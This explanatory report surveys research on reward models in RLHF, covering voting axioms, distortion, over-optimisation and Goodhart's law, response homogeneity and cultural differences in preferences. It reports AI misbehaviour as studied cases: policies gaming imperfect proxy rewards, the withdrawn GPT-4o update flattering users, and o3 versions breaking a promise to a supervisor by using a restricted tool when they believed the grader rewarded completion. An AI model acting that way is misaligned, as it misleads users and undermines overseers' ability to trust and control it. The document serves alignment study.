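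Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied reward models that score each response as a weighted sum of fixed features, as happens when developers train only the last layer. They proved that for a wide range of loss functions, including the standard one, the best-fitting reward model can rank response B above response A even when every annotator prefers A.

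Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why with an example that needs only one annotator. In a concrete version, the annotator gives detail a weight of 0.5 and accuracy a weight of 1. Response B is the baseline, with a value of 0. Response A has 1 unit more detail, so the annotator values it at 0.5. Response C has 0.1 units less detail and 0.1 units more accuracy, so the annotator values it at 0.05.

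If the squares of the reward model's weights must add up to 1, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on detail, about 1.00 compared with 0.06 on accuracy. This is because two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from the others almost entirely in detail. C then scores −0.09, below B's score of 0, although the only annotator prefers C to B.

Disagreement among annotators keeps the weights small, so nobody has to impose a limit on them. If some annotators choose A over B and others choose B over A, a large gap between the two scores raises the training loss whichever score is higher. Pairs that occur often or differ a great deal then have the most influence on the weights, and a unanimous preference about a small, unusual difference can be outweighed.

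A more flexible reward model can still fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure also occurs when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably limited parameters. They conjecture that it extends to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The proof fixes the reward model first and then constructs a set of responses on which it fails. For polynomials of degree 10, that set contains 112 carefully placed responses. The theorem doesn't show that such sets are common in real data.

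Complete agreement among many annotators is rare, so Hollender and Kraiczy suggest applying the result to written principles instead, with each principle treated as a voter. For example, a company might want responses to be helpful and free of toxic language. The failure is more worrying here, because a response can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive a higher reward.

Training respects unanimity if the reward model is a weighted sum of features, the differences between compared responses point in all directions equally often, and those differences all have the same size. A developer can equalise the sizes by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Equalising the directions may require giving some comparisons more weight or collecting new ones, and nobody has worked out how much data this would take.

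Dong and colleagues say this repair also makes the reward model follow majorities, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that majority preferences can still lose under their ideal conditions. They doubt that this is a fault. If 51% of votes come from people who care only about brevity and 49% from people who care only about warmth, a reward model that always followed the majority would ignore warmth. A shift of two percentage points would make it ignore brevity instead. Many developers would prefer a reward model that gives some weight to both.

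### How much average value RLHF can lose

Voting conditions classify a rule as passing or failing, whereas a developer may care more about how much worse off people are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by a ratio called distortion:

distortion = (highest achievable average utility) / (average utility of the trained policy)

taken over the worst possible population. A distortion of 3 means that some population gets only a third of the value it could have had.

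The paper assumes that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. A number s sets how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. (The paper calls it β, but this report uses β for the weight of the KL penalty.) With s = 5, a user who values A at 1 and B at 0 picks A 99.3% of the time, while a user who values them at 0.1 and 0 picks A only 62% of the time. Because users choose less consistently when their preferences are weaker, the votes carry some information about the strength of those preferences. Without that information, the Borda count would have infinite distortion.

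Some loss is still unavoidable. Suppose 20% of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. With s = 5, users split almost exactly evenly on every pair of responses, so nobody can tell from the votes which response is special. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, and each of the others has 0.08. With many responses to choose from, a method that has to pick at random will usually pick one with a utility of 0.08.

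Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

which is about 2.5 when s = 5 and 5 when s = 10. For RLHF without a KL penalty, the distortion is at most D², or about 6.4 and 25. For large s it is at least roughly s, which is twice the unavoidable minimum. (Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on the comparisons without a single score, attains the minimum.)

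A limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model makes the result for RLHF much worse. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with s. A numerical version of their construction, with s = 10, has three responses:

| Response | Value to 4,999 users in 5,000 | Value to 1 user in 5,000 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 |

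C beats both A and B almost every time, but B beats C slightly more often than A does. Most of B's wins come from the one user in 5,000 who loves it. If nearly all comparisons are against C, the reward model therefore scores B above A. This would do no harm if the policy could write C, which scores highest. But if the starting model almost never writes C and the KL limit keeps it that way, the policy moves from A towards B, which is worth 500 times less than A on average.

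The example shows that a reward model can be right about the best response and badly wrong about the responses the policy will actually produce. But the example is very contrived, because for B to score above A, C has to be about 21,000 times as common in the comparison data as either of them, while the starting model hardly ever writes C.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which describes RLHF in its subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner", Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), again including Haghtalab, analyse a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. They trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and the responses that the starting model writes. In a representative case, the distortion grows roughly as s × B, where B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the annotators' comparisons and its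 frequency in the starting model's output. Even a thousandfold mismatch therefore adds a factor of only about 7. With no mismatch, the distortion is proportional to s, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. In their lay summary, they conclude that differences between users do not usually make RLHF break down by themselves.

This reply largely succeeds on the narrow question of average utility. It also gives developers a reason to collect comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. Reusing comparisons of another model's responses is riskier. Gölz and colleagues see a similar risk in Chatbot Arena, which ranks models using the same Bradley–Terry fit and shows users new and highly ranked models more often than others. They prove that the distortion can be unlimited when the two sides of a comparison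 are not drawn independently.

"Decent" is still a modest standard, because a distortion proportional to s allows a population to lose most of the value it could have had, although such worst cases may be rare. Distortion also depends only on average utility. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, so distortion treats them as equally good. Someone who cares about equality would choose the first. One way to reflect that preference is to multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. For one person from each half, the first response then scores 4 and the second scores 3. With only one comparison from each annotator, no training method can reliably determine which of the two responses is more equal.

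## What happens when a model is trained hard against an imperfect score

Every reward model misjudges some responses. How much harm this does depends on how hard developers train against the score. With t, the strength of optimisation, in place of 1/β, the earlier formula for the trained policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(t × r(x, y))

Here π₀ is the starting model, and a weak KL penalty means a large t. (Halpern and colleagues write β for the strength itself.)

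Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often and 60% of annotators prefer the first. The Bradley–Terry score gap is ln 1.5, so the trained policy's odds of giving the first response are 1.5 to the power t, where t is the strength of training. When t is 1, the policy gives the first response 60% of the time, which matches the vote. When t is 10, it does so about 98% of the time. Training has turned a modest majority into near-uniform behaviour, although the annotators' preferences are the same.

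Errors grow in the same way. If a response's score is 0.3 too high, its odds are too high by a factor of 1.35 when t is 1 and by a factor of 20 when t is 10.

Rare responses are a particular danger because annotators seldom see them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses. The starting model produces a good one (quality 0.9) and a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time each, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The score is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature. If only the bad response has this feature, at a value of 1, the results are:

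| Strength t | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate training helps because the score correctly ranks the two common responses, but harder training leads the model to the response that the score overrates. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would think the model was steadily improving.

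When a system acts over many steps, even a small error in the score can make the highest-scoring policy a bad one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that is correct except that it gives a preparatory stage a twentieth of the reward for finishing the task. Suppose finishing earns 100 but is possible only once every 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 per step. Waiting at the preparatory stage earns 5 per step, so the policy that scores highest on the proxy never finishes the task.

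### When the score leaves something out

A score can also fail by ignoring something that people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this leaves people worse off than before the system started. They make four main assumptions:

1. People care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
2. All the attributes draw on shared resources, which limit how much of everything there can be.
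3. The proxy rises with some attributes and ignores the others.
4. The system keeps improving the proxy as far as the resources allow.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose one of them were still above its minimum. The system could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

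This might not matter if people cared little about the ignored attributes. The second theorem adds the condition that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can ensure this, because further gains in a counted attribute are then worth less than what they displace. Under this condition, optimising the proxy pushes total value below any given level, provided an ignored attribute can fall far enough.

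Suppose a chatbot answers a medical question in 12 sentences, divided among explanation, reassurance and warnings. The value of each part is the square root of its number of sentences. The reward doesn't count warnings, and the starting model gives too many of them.

| Explanation | Reassurance | Warnings | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
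| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The result depends on every assumption. If each sentence were worth the same, the total would be 12 in every row, and losing the warnings would not reduce it. If warnings had their own space outside the 12 sentences, the policy would gain nothing by cutting them. If good explanations always contained warnings, the policy could not cut the warnings and keep the explanations. The loss cannot exceed 4.90 because there can't be fewer than zero warnings. It could be unlimited only if it involved something that can keep getting worse, such as a user's health.

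Giving warnings a little weight hardly helps, even though a reward model processes the whole response and need not ignore any of it. If the proxy counts warnings at a tenth of their true value, the highest-scoring answer contains only about 0.06 of a sentence of warnings.

This theorem represents true value as a single number, so it shows the danger of an incomplete score but does not establish whether a complete one could exist.

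### Goodhart's law and noise

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) quote it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law covers several mechanisms, of which random noise is the mildest.

Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Among responses that score s above the average, true quality is above its own average by

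s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If true quality and the noise in the score have equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average is about 1 point above average in true quality. Selecting for higher scores still improves quality, but only by half as much as the score rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of noise cannot reduce true quality, although noise with occasional enormous errors might.

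Quality falls only when the reward model's errors are concentrated in the responses that optimisation favours. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a reward model trained on data where longer answers are usually better may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers far longer than any that annotators compared. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same for every response does no harm. A reward model's average error is therefore a poor guide to how much damage training against it will do.

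### Measurements of over-optimisation

Tracing the rise and fall with human judgements would have been very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They generated 100,000 comparisons from its scores, which they called gold scores, and used them to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

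Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold scores followed these formulas closely:

- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The a term is the initial gain, and the b term is the decline that eventually exceeds it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

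The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold scores.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used newer models to study how far a given amount of data allows optimisation to go. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. Their theory predicts that the largest possible gain in true quality is roughly

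σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread in true quality, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds ln(pM), further optimisation brings no benefit and risks doing harm.

The measured peaks fitted this square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern well, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Under either pattern, the gain grows slowly as data is added. If it were exactly proportional to √ln M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

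Both experiments treat the gold model's judgements as correct by definition and measure how a proxy's errors grow. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, they don't measure any gap between what annotators choose and what people value.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) compared a proxy reward with accuracy in legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. Over the whole run, accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples fell by 43 percentage points. Meanwhile, the responses grew by an average of 86 words and used more citations and legal jargon.

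### Narrower responses

In the 60–40 example, the model almost never gives the response that 40% of annotators prefer. If this happened for many prompts, models would give much the same answers over and over.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' responses are. They had 25 models each respond 50 times to 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries. They converted the responses into lists of numbers and calculated how similar these were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

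*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures lack a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues compare them only with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of such pairs also exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

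Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. People have used that image since antiquity, and nobody has yet collected reliable human answers to the same request, so it is unclear whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. The models could still produce other ideas after training. When the researchers reworded their prompts, for instance by asking for a poet's startling imagery, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%.

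Neither study shows that RLHF causes the repetition. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, alignment and contamination with other models' output as possible causes. They also found a weakness in reward models that could contribute. They had 25 people rate each of 750 responses and compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores matched people's ratings less well among responses of similar quality, and also where annotators disagreed. The first result is partly unavoidable, because correlations weaken when ratings barely differ. But if reward models give different scores to equally good responses, strong optimisation will favour some of those responses even though they are no better than the others.

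### Flattery in GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows a more direct link between a change in reward and a change in behaviour. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the weight given to each affects how the models behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the combined changes in the update weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

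The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. That trial relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal, so it was unlikely to expose the model's flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured flattery, and OpenAI launched it because the other results were good. The release began on 24 April, and OpenAI started to withdraw it four days later.

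OpenAI gives no measurements and calls this an early assessment. The update also changed several other things, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so the effect of the ratings alone is unknown. The case also does not show that a single score was inadequate, because separate scores for accuracy, warmth and safety would not have prevented the flattery if OpenAI had still given users' immediate approval too much weight.

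### Models that reason about the grader

A capable model may also learn what earns reward in training and pursue it directly. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but warned that later systems might.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study a related tendency, reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and an honest one act alike whenever the grader rewards honesty, so the researchers had to change the model's beliefs about the grader to tell them apart.

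Researchers took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy of each on documents with the two preferences swapped. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, even though it needed the tool to finish the task.

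| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. It also grew, on average, in coding tests where the only conflict was over style.

The invented documents in this experiment describe graders for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, not rewards learned from human preferences. The paper counts reward models as graders, but its results do not show that RLHF produces the same tendency. If RLHF did, a better score would not fully fix the problem, because the model might behave well only where it predicted that the score would apply.

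### Limiting the damage

Imperfect scores can still be useful despite over-optimisation. InstructGPT was a clear improvement on GPT-3 even though its reward model was imperfect. In both examples above, true value rose before it fell, so developers can keep much of the benefit if they stop training before the fall.

The KL penalty is the usual safeguard because it keeps t finite. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, however, it worked no better than stopping training early. For a given divergence from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

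Either method requires developers to know when to stop, and they cannot judge that from the proxy score because it keeps rising. KL divergence is also an unreliable guide. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. In the legal experiment, the recorded divergence was still below 0.01 when accuracy had fallen to 33%. That figure may be an average per token (a word or part of a word), which training software often reports, and the total for a long answer would then be much larger. Developers therefore need a separate measure of quality that does not miss the same problems as the proxy.

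Another safeguard is an ensemble, a group of reward models that all score the same response. If their scores for an unusual response disagree, the developer can use the lowest one or apply a penalty. According to the title of a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". They offer little protection against errors that all the reward models share, and shared errors are likely if the models learned from the same annotators.

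Developers can also collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds raises the final gold score by

b × d × ln k

Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. Wang and colleagues likewise report that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

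Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the stronger result that, in their model, if people keep updating the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most, every round improves true value until those attributes matter no more than the ones left out. This holds only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and if people know which attributes matter most. Recent feedback alone does not guarantee that knowledge, since users were also rating current responses when they gave GPT-4o's agreeable answers a thumbs-up.

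## How cultural differences fare in reward models

Whether a response is polite, rude, true or loaded can depend on expectations that one community shares and another does not. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) call such a set of expectations an interpretive frame. They illustrate it with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia dates from 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. For someone in Sabah or Sarawak, 1957 is the year a different territory became independent.

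Frames also affect tone. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want the chatbot to mention the support of their faith, while others would prefer a secular reply about how healing takes time.

Cultural values can also differ within a country. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 49% of young Malaysians supported continued privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups), while 48% favoured equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia (mainly Sabah and Sarawak) favoured equal treatment. A score for the average young Malaysian would rate the two positions almost equally, which would not reflect the views of either Malay or East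 Malaysian respondents. In the United States, *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models generally scored replies in mainstream English higher than replies in African American Language, even when the prompt was in African American Language.

### A test with Malaysian judges

Chua and colleagues studied how often people find more than one response acceptable. They took topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, turned them into prompts with a language model, and used three models to write three responses to each prompt. Twenty Malaysians of Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous backgrounds judged the responses, with three people assigned to each prompt. They marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a short reason, but did not have to choose the best one.

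Of the 107 prompts, 85 (79%) had two or more responses that at least two of the three judges accepted. A procedure that keeps only the response with the most votes would discard the others. For a prompt about a village proverb, all three judges accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted a response that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than a personal insult. The procedure would discard the second response.

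The 79% is weaker evidence of cultural frames than it looks, because the judges accepted 65% of all responses. If each judge had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The researchers checked for indiscriminate acceptance by testing whether judges who accepted more responses agreed with the majority less often. They found no such relation, but random acceptance would not produce one either. The judges' written reasons are better evidence, and the paper includes a handful as illustrations.

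The study did not train a reward model, and keeping only one winning response discards more than scoring every response does. In 44 of the 107 prompts, at least two responses tied for first place, and a reward model could preserve those ties by giving the responses the same score. But when developers train a policy heavily to maximize the score, it gives the highest-scoring response almost every time, so the alternatives are again mostly lost.

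One of the paper's arguments also applies to reward models. A ranking doesn't show whether the second-place response is acceptable or wrong, and neither do Bradley–Terry scores, because they have no natural zero. Rating responses as acceptable or not would provide a dividing line, which a single score could record. The independence question is also easier than it first appears, because one response can give both dates and explain them, and a reward model can rank that response first. Combining perspectives is harder in a condolence message, since a paragraph that is half religious and half secular may please nobody.

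### Evidence from more countries

Larger studies show that the differences extend well beyond one country. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected the written requests for truthfulness and politeness described earlier from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The same people also held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. At the start of each conversation, the participant rated responses from up to four models on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked them to have some conversations about their values and some about subjects that divide their community.

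The models' rankings varied with place and topic. Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Zephyr-7B did well on controversial subjects but not in conversations without a set theme, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Chance may explain some of the regional shifts, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. But Kirk and colleagues report that people's preferences still differed within groups of near-identical prompts. In one such group, about whether God exists, seven prompts came from religious participants and seven from non-religious ones.

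In the American sample, which roughly matched the census, the most popular model came first in only 45% of the opening comparisons in which it appeared. People agreed to some extent, since chance would give 25% with four responses to choose from. But whichever model a developer chose, a large share of users would have preferred another. The participants all spoke English, and the full sample was disproportionately White, Western and educated, so it may well understate how much people differ worldwide.

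Zhang, Milli and colleagues looked at the stage before training and asked whether the responses that annotators see differ enough to reveal what the annotators value. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each, three of which the researchers had selected by hand. For most prompts, two of those three took opposite sides on a dimension of values and the third was balanced. The two main dimensions come from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression.

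In every country, people's average choices centred near the balanced position, with many people on each side. Some of this spread must be due to chance, since each person's position on a dimension depends on only about seven choices. The models varied much less. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their averages were both secular and self-expressive, compared with only 41% of people's scores.

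Developers usually collect comparisons by sampling several responses from models like these. In sets of four, a traditional response appeared only 15% of the time on average, and a survival-oriented one 30%. Annotators cannot choose a response that nobody shows them. The effect on a reward model is easy to see in a small example. Suppose the score is

r = w₁ × religiousness + w₂ × clarity

If the two responses in every pair are equally secular, the difference between their scores is w₂ times their difference in clarity. The weight on secularity, w₁, drops out of the loss, so every value of w₁ fits the data equally well, no matter how many annotators are recruited or how many of them are devout.

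Zhang, Milli and colleagues found a simple remedy. They asked one model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values. Traditional responses then appeared in 60% of sets and survival-oriented ones in 53%. They also trained Llama models towards each of the four values in turn, using several methods, including direct preference optimisation. The fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time when trained on ordinary samples, but won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons when trained on the more varied responses. GPT-4o chose the preferred responses for training and also judged the results, so the experiment shows what a method can learn from each kind of data, but not how much real people would like the trained models.

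The researchers then used varied responses to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. PRISM has only one annotator per prompt, but in this dataset at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers study disagreement directly.

### Three causes of cultural error

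When a reward model favours a condolence that is wrong for the user's culture, the model may lack information about that culture, its developers may have recruited too few annotators from it, or training may have pooled those annotators' judgements with everyone else's. Critics of RLHF often treat these causes as one, although each needs a different remedy.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models lack cultural knowledge. Its benchmark has 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures. Each prompt comes with one response that fits the culture and others that models wrote from deliberately mismatched cultural references. Picking at random from four responses would succeed 25% of the time. The best result was 76.5%, from a large language model that generates its judgement as text. The best model with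 a single-score output reached 73.0% with about a ninth of the size. Results were worse for languages with less training data, and questions about values were the hardest. Most of the reward models relied more on surface features, such as explicit cultural labels, than on cultural content.

Developers can add missing cultural knowledge to a reward model and keep the single score. *CRISP* (2026) trained single-score reward models on preferences about culturally specific situations, and these models selected better responses than general reward models, including some much larger ones. An automatic evaluator provided the training labels, so the result depends on how accurate its judgments about those cultures are. For broad values, a lack of knowledge may not be the main problem. The Llama model that seldom wrote traditional responses by default did so readily when prompted for variety.

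A reward model can also fail to use information in the prompt. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built 1,097 test cases, each with four responses in different styles and a set of prompts that each called for one of them. For example, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asked for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models, which wrote out its rankings, picked the right response 49.3% of the time, against 25% for chance. The best single-score model reached 49.2% and was far more consistent, ranking all four responses the same way across three wordings of a prompt in 58% of cases, compared with 16% for the top model. The benchmark covers only style, in English, and language models wrote its prompts and responses. Still, a reward model that overlooks a stated wish for plain language will probably also miss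 an unstated rule about how to address an elder.

The other two causes are easier to tell apart with numbers. Suppose 90% of annotators come from a community where four in five people prefer the secular condolence, and 10% come from one where four in five prefer the religious one. Overall, 74% prefer the secular response, so its score is 1.05 higher. Recruiting equal numbers from both communities corrects the imbalance, making the vote 50–50 and the score gap zero. But the religious-leaning community gains little, because when the scores are equal the policy keeps the starting model's tendencies, and the models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested mostly gave secular responses.

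Recruiting people fairly and then pooling their preferences therefore produces a fairer average, but that average may still suit few of them. If the prompt reveals the user's community, the reward model can learn to score the secular response 1.39 higher than the alternative for one community and 1.39 lower for the other. The language of the prompt sometimes reveals the community, but a Malaysian from Penang and one from Sabah may type the same English sentence.

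Developers can make pooling worse by replacing individual votes with the majority's answer. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026), in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, trained a language model on 366 Indonesian value dilemmas, each with answers from five citizens. Accuracy was 65.1% when they trained on majority answers and 68.9% when they kept all five votes. Their model chose among four fixed answers and was not a reward model, but the result probably applies to reward models too, because the standard reward-model loss can reproduce the vote shares only if the votes remain in the data.

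Even a complete set of votes can fail to show which response is best. Kirk told the Oxford Internet Institute that a model helping to plan a wedding should at least know that weddings differ and ask a follow-up question. Suppose half of users want a plan for a religious wedding and half want one for a civil wedding. Everyone ranks their own kind of plan first, a follow-up question second and the other plan last. Each response then wins half its comparisons with each of the others, so all three get the same score. If annotators instead mark each response as acceptable or not, as the Malaysian judges did, and everyone accepts the question and their own kind of plan but rejects the other plan, the question gets 100% approval and each plan gets 50%. A single score fitted to these ratings ranks the question first.

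Using a single score causes some of the loss of cultural differences when annotators' preferences are pooled, because it imposes one ranking on everyone whose prompts look the same. Some of the loss also comes from asking people only which response is better, and developers could recover that part by asking a different question. The single score doesn't cause the problems that come from missing knowledge or missing annotators.

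### Unstable measurements

Much of the evidence about culture and language models comes from survey questions. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), for example, found that models' answers for different countries were very similar and close to the middle of the scale, unlike the real survey results.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) question whether such tests measure anything stable. They gave five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A researcher could therefore make a model's answers look more like those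 of one country or another by changing how the questions are presented.

They also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o places a higher value on lives in some countries than in others. The model showed clear preferences when it had to favour one country, but it chose a neutral option every time once the researchers added one. Telling models to answer as people from a particular country did not work well. Even with optimised prompts, the models' answers were almost twice as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another.

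This objection doesn't affect what people chose in PRISM or in the YouGov survey. It affects the finding that models are secular by default less than it would affect a questionnaire, because the finding comes from open-ended replies to everyday requests, which the researchers sampled 20 times per model. But the finding depends on GPT-4o to classify the replies. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) reports that reward models also favour secular and self-expressive responses when given no information about the user, and that they give style more weight than values. Khan and colleagues did not test reward models, but reward models have a similar weakness. In *RMGAP*, rewording a prompt changed even the best single-score model's ranking of the four responses in 42% of cases.

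One way to address this sensitivity to wording is to average results over many versions of a prompt. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, reports that a values survey of Google's older PaLM model was more reliable with sets of reworded prompts than with single prompts. Averaging gives researchers a steadier measurement, but it doesn't help a user who types one wording and receives one response. Khan and colleagues, who do not consider cultural tests fundamentally invalid, recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and have others try to overturn the results.

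### Differences within a culture

Training a separate reward model for each culture would repeat, on a smaller scale, the mistake of compressing different values into one score. A Malaysian reward model, for example, would still apply the same ranking of responses to people in Penang and people in Sabah.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang et al., 2026) measured how much variation such a model would ignore. Its dataset, Re³Culture, covers more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with over 150 from each. On a standard values questionnaire, differences between demographic groups within a culture averaged 0.306, almost as large as the 0.354 between cultures. But culture was still informative, since a random subset of people from a community represented it better than the full sample from another community did, even when the subset was smaller.

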